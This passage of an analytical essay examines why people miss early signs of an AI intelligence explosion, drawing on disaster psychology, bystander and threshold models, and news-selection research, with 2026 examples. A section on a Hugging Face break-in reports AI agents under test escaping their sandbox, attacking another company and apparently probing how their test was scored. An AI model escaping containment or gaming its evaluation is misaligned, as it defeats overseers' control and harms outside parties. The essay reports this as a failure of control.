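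Popular articles often claim that 70 or 80 percent of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. No field study measuring normalcy bias across disasters supports these figures, which appear to come from James Tyhurst's *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), a psychiatrist's account of fires and a flood in Canada. Tyhurst estimated that about three quarters of people were stunned and bewildered at the height of a disaster, between 12 and 25 percent stayed cool, and the rest behaved in plainly inappropriate ways. He was describing shock during a disaster, which is different from misreading a warning. Another 70 percent figure comes from the World Trade Center, where, according to the journalist Amanda Ripley, at least 70 percent of survivors talked to others before they left. This behaviour, known as milling, may or may not reflect disbelief.

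Applying these findings to AI requires more caution than applying those on exponential growth, where at least the arithmetic is the same. A flood arrives within hours and people can see the water, whereas an intelligence explosion might take years, and most of the early evidence would be in documents that few people read. Warnings also work better when they include instructions. Residents of a flooded street know what to do once they believe the warning, but an ordinary user who becomes convinced that AI research has accelerated has no comparable way to protect herself, so she may carry on as before even if she understood the warning.

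### Telling bias from judgement

The label "normalcy bias" is also easy to misuse. After a disaster, anyone who stayed put looks biased, and investigators rarely interview people who ignored a warning when nothing happened. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accuse every doubter of the bias, including those who have studied the evidence and found it weak. Doubters can't rebut the accusation, because any reason they give can be treated as further evidence of bias. They can likewise dismiss all concern as hype.

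A bias is a systematic error, so showing one requires a standard for what the person should have concluded from the evidence available at the time. The outcome alone doesn't provide that standard. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of rain, rain that day doesn't show that she is biased towards dry weather, but rain on half of the days she gives that forecast does.

An intelligence explosion would be a single event, so nobody can count outcomes like this, but one can still examine how a person responds to evidence. Suppose two readers, like the one in the earlier Bayesian example, put the chance that AI has begun to speed up its own development at 10 percent. Both accept the same report as strong evidence, which should bring them to 40 percent. The first raises her estimate to 35 percent but changes nothing in her life because she can't think of anything useful to do. The second moves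 only to 11 percent, explaining that companies always exaggerate, and treats the next two reports the same way. Both carry on as usual, but only the second has failed to respond to evidence he accepted as strong.

His small revision might be defensible if he had said beforehand that he wouldn't trust figures from an AI company, because it would then follow from a consistent rule. But it would count against him if he readily accepted the same company's figures when they showed slow progress. It is fair to ask both optimists and alarmists to apply the same standard of proof to evidence of fast and slow progress.

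The simplest precaution is to write down in advance what would change one's mind. Ryan Greenblatt had put a number on the speed-up he expected, so he and others could see how far his estimate fell below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Someone who had said only that AI progress would "continue" could have read METR's report as confirmation of that view.

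## How groups discourage people from acting on what they see

A person can weigh the evidence about AI well, decide in advance what would change her mind, see it happen and still say nothing because nobody around her seems concerned. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this silence in waiting rooms, crowds and small towns. Their work suggests one way that many people could notice an early sign of an intelligence explosion without any of them mentioning it.

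### The smoke experiment

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let white smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, and others sat in groups of three in which nobody knew what was coming. In a third version, one student sat with two actors who noticed the smoke, shrugged and carried on writing. The experimenters ended each session after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

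Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with the actors. According to a textbook hosted by CNM, a community college in New Mexico, somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three students, even after it had filled the room. If each student in a group had independently had the same 75 percent chance of reporting it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98 percent of the groups.

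The low figure for students with actors is easy to justify, since two calm companions are some evidence that nothing is wrong. The result for the groups of three is more troubling because nobody in them had any reason to be calm.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately share a view but each believes the others do not. When three students see smoke, each is uneasy but tries not to show it. Each then sees two calm faces and concludes that the smoke must be harmless. All three can see the smoke, but none of them knows that the other two are worried. Their worry is not common knowledge, which means something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on.

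The students' later accounts don't quite fit this. Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, quotes Latané and Darley's description of the interviews. Students who had stayed put said they had decided there was no fire. They thought the smoke was steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two students in different groups thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they hadn't paid much attention to the others. If they really believed there was no fire, the calm around them had changed their beliefs rather than made them hide their fear. Either way, each student's calm reassured the other two, although nobody had checked the smoke. A nurse whose colleagues seem relaxed about AI is in a similar position if none of them has read anything about how fast it is improving.

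### When bystanders do act

People also hold back when they can't see one another. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure during a conversation with people in other rooms. Because participants couldn't see the other listeners, calm faces could not have misled them. McGill University reports that in one such study, 85 percent sought help if they thought they were the only listener, 62 percent if they thought there was one other, and 31 percent if they thought there were four. Psychologists attribute the drop to diffusion of responsibility, which FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes as taking less responsibility because one assumes that others will step in.

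Diffusion of responsibility does less damage than misleading calm. If five listeners each have an independent 31 percent chance of seeking help, the chance that at least one does is 84 percent, almost the same as for a listener who is alone. The groups in the smoky room, where people could see one another's faces, did much worse than a student alone. Someone who reads about AI and assumes that scientists or regulators would have spoken up if it mattered may therefore be right to rely on them, unless those experts are also judging the danger by how calm their colleagues look.

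Later research found limits to the bystander effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), by Peter Fischer and colleagues, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, people helped less when others were present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which Fischer and colleagues think people recognise faster and more clearly. It was also weaker among people who knew each other, and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than passive actors.

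Richard Philpot and colleagues watched street-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa for *Would I Be Helped?* (2020). At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. The smoke experiment therefore doesn't show that crowds generally ignore danger.

These findings are less reassuring about AI than about street fights, because the early signs of an intelligence explosion are ambiguous even to METR's researchers, whereas a fight is unmistakable. The signs are more like smoke that could be steam, and people are most influenced by others' reactions when a situation is ambiguous in this way.

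### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual work about as well as a person. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke leave when they hear an alarm. He thinks they leave because the alarm makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so they won't look foolish.

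For AI, Yudkowsky expects many warning signs but no clear signal that it is time to act. Critics can always reply that a machine's latest achievement only shows that the task was easier than people had thought, and they have often been right, as with chess. Prominent researchers had said publicly that, to be convinced AGI was near, they would have to see how to build it with their current tools, find that their own work was no longer difficult, or be impressed by how intelligent a machine seemed in conversation. Yudkowsky thought that all of these would come too late to serve as a warning. Many users now find chatbots impressive in conversation, but experts still disagree about what that implies.

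Yudkowsky also doubts that people who make confident public statements about AI have thought much about them. At a conference, he heard a panel of well-known researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had been saying what sounded respectable and had not tried to forecast until he asked.

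His essay includes a test that anyone can use. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years, but feels this is too uncertain to act on. She should imagine that everyone else also put the chance at 50 percent and agreed on what to do. If acting would then feel natural, her hesitation was about other people, since her estimate of the risk has not changed.

Yudkowsky is probably right that signs of an intelligence explosion will remain open to dispute. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the strongest public sign so far, yet critics could still attribute much of the acceleration to hiring, spending or catching up with rivals. The evidence is much weaker for his claim that such signs will leave most people waiting until it is too late, since people have often acted on disputable signs before.

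### Grace's reply

Grace strongly agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but rejects its account of fire alarms. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm rang as the smoke came in. The participant who was alone got up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. Dominic Abrams, a professor who appears in the film, told Grace that the participants were real but that nobody had written up the results. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and alarms. She isn't sure how well the evidence supports their reluctance to leave as an explanation for the deaths.

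Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is mostly for other reasons. They wake people who are asleep and warn those who haven't seen the smoke. In schools and dormitories, an authority has decided in advance that everyone must leave, and the noise is unbearable. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to besides her own judgement. This doesn't require a sudden moment of common knowledge, and it is already possible with AI. A worried person can cite a survey of researchers or a measurement by METR, instead of saying only that AI frightens her.

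Grace's main point is that a group's concern about a danger usually grows gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third goes to look. She thinks concern about damage to the ozone layer grew roughly this way. A few scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. In the 1970s, a small number of biologists also raised concerns about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and other scientists opposed them right up to the conference at Asilomar in California where the field discussed precautions.

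She is also unsure that people stay put because they are ashamed of looking afraid. She would find it just as hard to leave a room full of people if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. This suggests a more general reluctance to do what nobody else is doing. Groups may also judge some risks better than nervous individuals do.

Grace has the better account of how groups normally respond to danger, but the process she describes is slow. Chemists published the first warning about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments didn't sign the Montreal Protocol to protect it until 1987. On the explosive path of the simple growth model, AI becomes 68 times as capable in three years. Grace concedes that the gradual process is not obviously adequate, and she says in a footnote that she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late.

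She adds that people build fire alarms. They could do the same for AI by choosing a measurement and agreeing in advance what to do when it passes a certain level. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research is an alarm of this kind, but it is flawed because Anthropic decides whether it has gone off. In August 2026, Anthropic and METR's reviewers disagreed about how close the threshold was.

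### How one person can change the outcome

Even a group of worried people may do nothing if nobody is willing to start. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explains this using each person's threshold, which is the number of others she has to see acting before she will act herself.

Mark Granovetter's "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still gets broken, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter and the riot ends there. A newspaper would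 report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

For a large crowd, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share acting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when r no longer changes. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, this equation leaves about 4 people out of 100 acting. With a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone joins. No observer could tell these two crowds apart beforehand.

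Real crowds are probably less fragile than this because people don't follow exact rules. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) treats each person's choice as slightly random. In one version, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one person acting still has a 45 percent chance of joining, so one missing person rarely stops the process. Small amounts of randomness made the outcome more predictable, especially in large groups, and could start a movement in a group that had no natural leader.

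Both models imply that silence is poor evidence of what people think. A nurse may hear nobody on her ward talk about AI, even though half of her colleagues would join in if two others did. If a doctor on another floor speaks up, that doesn't count towards her threshold unless she hears about it. But the models can't show that a silent group is secretly worried, because people who don't care are also silent.

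### Knowing and not talking

Sometimes everyone in a community knows a fact, and knows that the others know it, but no one mentions it. The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel calls this a conspiracy of silence in *The Elephant in the Room* (2006). It takes at least two people, one to avoid the subject and another to let it go unmentioned. Each person who joins in makes the silence harder to break, and people usually don't mention that they are avoiding the subject either.

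For *Living in Denial* (2011), Kari Norgaard spent the unusually warm winter of 2000–2001 in a Norwegian town she calls Bygdaby. The snow came about two months late, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. The people she met knew about climate change and took it seriously. They remarked on the strange weather but rarely said more, and climate change was almost absent from local politics. Norgaard found that the subject made people feel afraid, guilty and helpless, and that local habits of conversation helped them avoid those feelings. People were expected to keep small talk light and to discuss problems the town could solve.

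Her study covers one town and depends on her interpretation of what people said and left out. Some residents may have been silent because they found the subject dull. Their reaction when someone raises it is a better guide than their silence, because bored people's attention wanders, while people who are avoiding a subject tend to make a joke or look uncomfortable.

Organised silence is easy to confuse with other reasons for saying nothing. A nurse who never mentions the pace of AI progress could be in any of these situations:

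| Reason for her silence | What she thinks | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | She hasn't heard that progress has sped up | Information |
| Pluralistic ignorance | She is concerned but believes her colleagues are not | Learning what they think |
| Organised silence | She and her colleagues all know, but it isn't a subject for the staff room | An occasion on which raising it is normal |
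| Powerlessness | She is concerned and would say so, but sees no point | Something useful to do |

The reasons can overlap, as they did in Bygdaby, where people avoided the subject partly because they felt helpless. But a campaign that only supplies information will do little for people who already have it.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

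John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described the letter in terms that also fit the smoke experiment. He signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists other senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

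The letter is good evidence that concern had become easier to express inside the industry. When 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. About 90 times as many people signed the 2026 letter, including OpenAI's chief scientist, who gave his name and title. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the 2024 group was criticising how companies treat staff who speak out, and the 2026 signatories had much less to fear. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of being able to pace development. Meta declined to comment, so its employees may have taken a larger risk.

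The letter's wording also made it easier to sign. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that the drafters asked only for preparation, used "pacing" rather than words such as "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how great the risk was. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter made it common knowledge that many insiders want the option of slowing down, though it doesn't show that they think an intelligence explosion has begun.

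The letter kept gaining signatures after publication. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 on 28 July, and thezvi counted 1,224 shortly afterwards. Some of the 90 newcomers may have been waiting for others to sign first, as in Granovetter's crowd, but they could equally have been away when the letter came out. The letter's effect is also hard to isolate because, a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its test models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems, which gave people a separate reason to talk about the subject.

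A company that can talk about slowing down may still be unable to do it. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone badly wants to act but has a threshold of 1, meaning that each member will act only after someone else has. Nobody starts, so nobody acts. If AI companies are in that position, common knowledge of their concern will not be enough, and they will need an agreement that lets several of them slow down at the same time.

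### Amodei's essay and the resignations

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for its rivals. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

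This counts against part of Yudkowsky's argument. In 2017 he predicted that the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about AGI even when it was nearly complete. In September 2026 the heads of two leading companies were doing the opposite. That goes against his prediction if AGI was close, and if it was still far away, they were willing to look alarmed earlier than he expected. Grace had suggested that a famous person's warning could work more like a fire alarm than any technical achievement does, because it lets other people worry without relying on their own judgement.

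But people who hear an alarm also know what to do, and Amodei's proposals were for companies and governments. A nurse who read and believed the essay would have found little in it that she could act on. She could also reasonably have discounted it, since a company ahead of its competitors may benefit from a general slowdown, and claims about powerful AI can attract investors.

Resignations are harder to dismiss as marketing. In September, Jacob Coxon left his job as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk. His resignation is weaker evidence that the climate had changed, because others had already left and spoken out. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023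 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and several OpenAI researchers left and criticised the company in 2024.

Resignations can even suggest that people still find it hard to speak. If an employee has to leave before she can describe a danger, her former colleagues may learn to keep quiet. It is better evidence that people can speak freely when employees voice the same concern and keep their jobs. As far as anyone has reported, the July signatories kept theirs, but many had signed a much milder statement than Coxon's.

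### What would show that people feel freer to speak

None of this shows that ordinary users found it easier to talk about AI speeding up its own development. People answer pollsters in private, so polls taken after these events can show whether more people were concerned, but not whether they felt freer to say so to others. To find that out, researchers would have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think.

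Suppose that 60 percent of a hospital's staff are concerned about the pace of AI, but their average guess is that only 20 percent of their colleagues are. If the guess rises to 50 percent and the true figure stays at 60, pluralistic ignorance has fallen even though the staff are no more concerned than before. If concern instead rises to 80 percent while the guess stays at 20, more of the staff are concerned, but they still don't know how many of their colleagues are. A poll of the staff's own views would show no change in the first case and a large one in the second.

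An experiment on student drinking is a good model for measuring these effects. Many students are privately less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believe their classmates to be. In *Exposing pluralistic ignorance*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had some new students discuss this misunderstanding in a group, while others discussed how individuals make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misunderstanding reported drinking significantly less than the others. The results are self-reported, but the comparison group and the long delay make them much more informative than a survey taken the next day.

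Researchers could run a similar study of AI by telling some people about the July letter and others about an AI product launch, then asking both groups months later whether they had discussed the pace of AI with family, friends or colleagues. Yale researchers have long asked Americans how often they discuss global warming with people they know, so the question would be easy to adapt. If the group told about the letter had discussed the pace of AI more, that would be direct evidence that the letter had made concern easier to express.

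Grace suggests that people who are afraid to raise a worry in front of a large group should start with one person, because asking a friend whether she has noticed something is much easier than announcing it to a room. If the nurse asks four colleagues separately what they make of the news about AI, she will learn more about what they think than from months of listening in the staff room. She will also give each of them one more person to count towards their threshold.

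## How news coverage selects what the public hears about AI progress

The nurse's colleagues can only tell her what they have heard, and much of what people hear about AI research comes from the news. Journalists can cover only a small part of what happens each day, and it is much easier to report a product launch or a break-in than to report that research inside a company has been getting gradually faster since last autumn.

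### Why events make news and trends often don't

Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965) lists twelve factors that make editors more likely to report an event. The first is frequency, meaning the time an event takes to unfold. A murder is over between one issue of a daily paper and the next, so the paper can tell the whole story. A slower process goes unreported unless it reaches a climax. For example, newspapers ignore the building of a dam but cover its inauguration. Other factors favour news that is unambiguous, unexpected or bad, or that a reporter can describe as the act of a particular person.

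Galtung and Ruge derived the list mostly from common-sense psychology and said they were proposing these effects, not demonstrating them. Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, looked for the factors in 1,276 lead stories from three British newspapers in March 1999. The second column of the table below gives their results for five of the factors, and the other two columns apply each factor to AI.

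| Factor | Share of lead stories | Launch of an AI product | Gradual acceleration of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 46% | Yes, there is a new product | No, specialists disagree about it |
| Involves elite people | 46% | Usually, the chief executive presents it | Only if one of them comments |
| Fits the daily rhythm | 37% | Yes, it has a date | No, it takes months |
| Negative | 36% | Seldom | Depends on the reader |
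| About particular persons | 33% | Often | No, it involves a whole department |

Most of the lead stories did not fit the daily rhythm. Many concerned trends or speculation, and some had no clear date. The test can't settle whether this counts against the theory, because Harcup and O'Neill saw only the stories that editors had printed. If nine out of ten possible stories were about slow trends, a front page with 37 percent events would show a strong preference for events. Interviews with journalists at the *Times*, which Harcup and O'Neill cite, support the theory better. The researcher who conducted them concluded that news criteria produce a picture of the world full of erratic, dramatic and uncomplicated surprises.

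Bednarek and Caple (2017), in *Delving into the Discourse*, criticise Galtung and Ruge for treating newsworthiness as inherent in events. The objection matters for AI because companies can manufacture an event. Harcup and O'Neill describe two further factors, proposed by the linguist Allan Bell. Editors favour stories they can schedule in advance and stories that arrive with text already written. A company launching a model supplies both a date and prepared text, but a change in the rate of progress comes with neither.

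### The issue-attention cycle

A slow problem that does get into the news may not stay there. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that public interest in a problem rises and falls in five stages, largely regardless of how bad the problem is. At first only experts and campaigners worry. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is briefly confident that someone will fix the problem. Next, people realise what they would have to give up to solve it. Their interest declines as they become discouraged or bored. Finally, the problem enters a long period of occasional attention, by which time another issue has usually taken its place.

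Coverage of gun control in the United States fits the pattern. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who describes an avalanche of coverage after a shooting, then an inevitable decline as journalists move on to fresher stories.

The best-known attempt to test Downs's theory across many issues is less convincing. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. But any uneven series has a highest decade, and changes to government organisations are a distant proxy for public attention. Their more useful finding is that activity did not fall back to its starting level, as Downs had predicted. In the five areas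 they could compare, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before. Nisbet (2006), who analysed 25 years of coverage of plant biotechnology, observed that researchers had often described such waves of attention but had hardly tested what drives them.

There is reasonable evidence that public attention comes in waves, but much less that it goes through five stages in a fixed order. The waves alone would cause trouble in an intelligence explosion. Downs was mostly thinking of problems such as poverty, which stay roughly as bad while the public looks elsewhere. But on the explosive path of the simple growth model, someone who lost interest after two years and looked again a year later would find AI about 12 times as capable.

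### What researchers have found in AI coverage

Researchers disagree about whether AI coverage is too gloomy or too enthusiastic, partly because they have studied different newspapers. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the lesson that each of 8,924 articles about AI seemed to teach. The articles appeared between January 2022 and September 2024 in 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles focused on risk, greed and scepticism, and about 33 percent were negative in tone, compared with 13 to 15 percent elsewhere.

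North American newspapers often take a negative tone on other subjects too. Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, and 41 percent of the North American ones were negative. After they adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. AI news that worries a reader in Toronto therefore partly reflects how Canadian and American journalists cover the news in general.

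Danish business coverage was much more positive. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and judged the headlines and subheadings positive in 47 percent and negative in 21 percent. A third of the articles were mainly about strategy and positioning. Companies that did not use AI hardly appeared.

Extreme risks get little space even in articles about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares this coverage across six world regions and finds that existential threats made up at most 9 percent of it, with the highest shares in Europe and the Middle East. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) draws on 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects. Three business titles, *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*, published almost a quarter of the American ones,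 so people who don't read the business press may miss much of the bad news about AI as well as the good.

Who speaks in an article also affects its tone. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* describes a 2018 study of six British outlets, in which nearly 60 percent of articles centred on industry products, announcements and initiatives. A later overview by the institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. However, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, finds a generally cautious tone that emphasises everyday uses and present effects over speculation about the future. Articles in which only developers or vendors discussed their own tools were more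 positive.

That caution protects readers against hype, but it also focuses their attention on what AI can do now. These studies measure the tone, topics and sources of coverage, which don't show whether progress is speeding up. An article can be balanced about a new chatbot and still leave out how much better it is than last year's.

Some AI companies also get far more coverage than others. The media-monitoring firm Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025. Its summary, *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), puts OpenAI's share of company-level coverage at 22 percent and Anthropic's at 4 percent. The strongest public evidence of an acceleration later came from Anthropic, so someone who followed only the most famous company could have missed it.

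### GPT-5 and the slowdown of August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. People had waited more than two years for it, and Altman had compared using it to consulting an expert with a doctorate. The launch presentation included bar charts whose heights did not match their numbers, users posted simple mistakes the model had made, and many demanded the old model back. Within a week Gary Marcus had called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport had asked in the *New Yorker*, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

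METR's measurements did not show a slowdown. It estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, was about an hour and a half. At that rate, task length doubles in roughly six months, slightly faster than the seven-month trend METR had reported in the spring. But the uncertainty range for GPT-5 ran from about one hour to nearly four and a half, so its lower end was below the central estimate for o3. One launch could not have established a slowdown or an acceleration.

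Because of the name GPT-5, readers expected an improvement as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The improvement over GPT-4 was enormous, since METR had estimated that GPT-4 could complete only tasks that take people about five minutes. But OpenAI had already released most of that improvement under other names, such as o1 and o3. By the time reporters covered the GPT-5 launch, users had had some of these improvements for about a year.

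Newport had a serious argument that companies were getting less from simply training bigger models and had turned to refining them in other ways. That can be true while overall progress continues at the same pace, because the refinements also contribute to it. Writers who concluded from a disappointing product that the technology had stalled were reporting a change that had not happened. Their timing was also bad, since METR later dated Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, two months after the product's launch.

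### Matt Shumer's warning

Six months later, in February 2026, a very different story spread when Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, posted an essay called *Something Big Is Happening* on X. He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus and most others thought they were overreacting. He wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job, that it was helping to build its successors, and that other office workers would soon go through what programmers had just been through.

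Marcus titled his reply to the essay *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so far fewer people must have read the long essay to the end. It was still a huge audience for an argument about recursive self-improvement. Shumer also told readers how fast METR thought AI was improving, which most product coverage doesn't do.

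Marcus objected that Shumer had given no data showing that the new systems could do complex work without errors. He also pointed out that METR's best-known figures count a task as within reach if the AI succeeds only half the time. Other critics recalled that in 2024 Shumer had announced a record-breaking AI model whose results outsiders could not reproduce, and had later apologised.

The comparison with Covid-19 exaggerates the speed of AI progress. When cases double every three days, as they did in the United States in March 2020, they grow 128-fold in three weeks. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, the fastest rate Shumer mentioned, it grows by only about 13 percent in three weeks, too little to leave anyone who ignored his essay unprepared by the end of the month.

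He was closer to the truth about the pace of AI progress than those who had announced a slowdown in August. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had already begun to speed up when he wrote. But he relied largely on his own experience at work, which METR's 2025 trial with programmers had shown to be an unreliable guide. The disruption he expected in other offices was also hard to find in that year's statistics. Readers could therefore have learned something roughly correct about AI research from his essay but expected changes in their own jobs too early. He had given the disruption one to five years, however, so he may yet be right.

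### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. In late August, METR reported that around 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The news agency AFP led its headline with "nearly 700 AI agents", and *Fortune* called the episode a rogue AI attack.

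The story fitted Galtung and Ruge's list very closely. The break-in took a few days, had an identifiable victim, was alarming and surprised almost everyone. METR's explanation was less dramatic than the headlines. It thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was being scored.

The coverage was justified because the incident revealed a failure of control that mattered whether or not AI progress was accelerating. But the incident was a weak early sign of an intelligence explosion, because it showed how skilled the agents were, not how fast they were improving.

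The story also shaped later coverage. When The Indian Express explained METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, it said the report came as the world was grappling with the security risks of autonomous agents after several hacking incidents. Once a subject has made the news, the next item about it gets in more easily, which Galtung and Ruge call continuity. The newspaper pointed out that METR's investigation was unrelated to the break-ins, but the break-ins had given journalists a reason to think their readers would care about it.

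### METR's report in the news

The acceleration described in METR's 5 November assessment of Anthropic had been under way for months, but the assessment gave journalists an event to report and a document with a date and a number in it. The Associated Press (AP) covered it the same day. KSL in Utah and ETV Bharat in India both ran the AP story, so someone who saw it in both countries would have had only one journalistic source.

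Reporters got the central finding right and paid attention to the caveats. The AP said the report was "peppered" with caveats and told readers about the redactions. It also explained that an outside assessment was news because most information about the technology and its risks had until then come from the AI companies. Infobae gave Spanish-speaking readers METR's full range of plausible values and METR's reasons for doubting its estimate.

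The headlines focused on Anthropic's apparent hypocrisy. Infobae's said that Anthropic had not put the brakes on AI, and the AP's contrasted the company's rapid progress with its chief executive's call to slow down. A contradiction between a chief executive and his company makes a better story than a change in the slope of an index. But METR had not investigated whether Anthropic had kept its word, and Amodei published his essay only seven weeks before the assessment ended, after most of the acceleration. A person who read just the headline would have come away thinking that Anthropic was hypocritical, and might not have noticed that AI was speeding up its own development.

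A small error on KSL's page shows how easily a finding can change in the retelling. METR had found that progress was twice as fast, but the summary above the story said that Anthropic was "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year". Taken literally, that means the speed of progress was increasing twice as quickly as before, which METR did not claim. The article's first sentence reported the finding correctly.

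Commentators went further than the reporters. A few days later, according to Salvaggio, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI was "a couple of months away" from matching the best human AI researchers. METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Patel's forecast may be correct, and it helps that people can soon check it. But anyone who mistook it for METR's finding would have believed in a change that METR had not observed.

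### Companies that warn about their own products

In August 2026, *Time* summarised the problem facing readers beneath the headline *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026). The magazine said that the people building AI fear that progress will soon accelerate violently, and asked, "Should we believe them?"

There are good reasons to doubt a company that says its AI may soon outdo human researchers, since it is also telling customers and investors that its product is extraordinary. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion when METR's report appeared. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry and the report as "commissioned by Anthropic". The description of METR is fair, because it depends heavily on companies for access, but "commissioned" could suggest that Anthropic paid for the report. Anthropic invited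 METR in but did not pay for the report.

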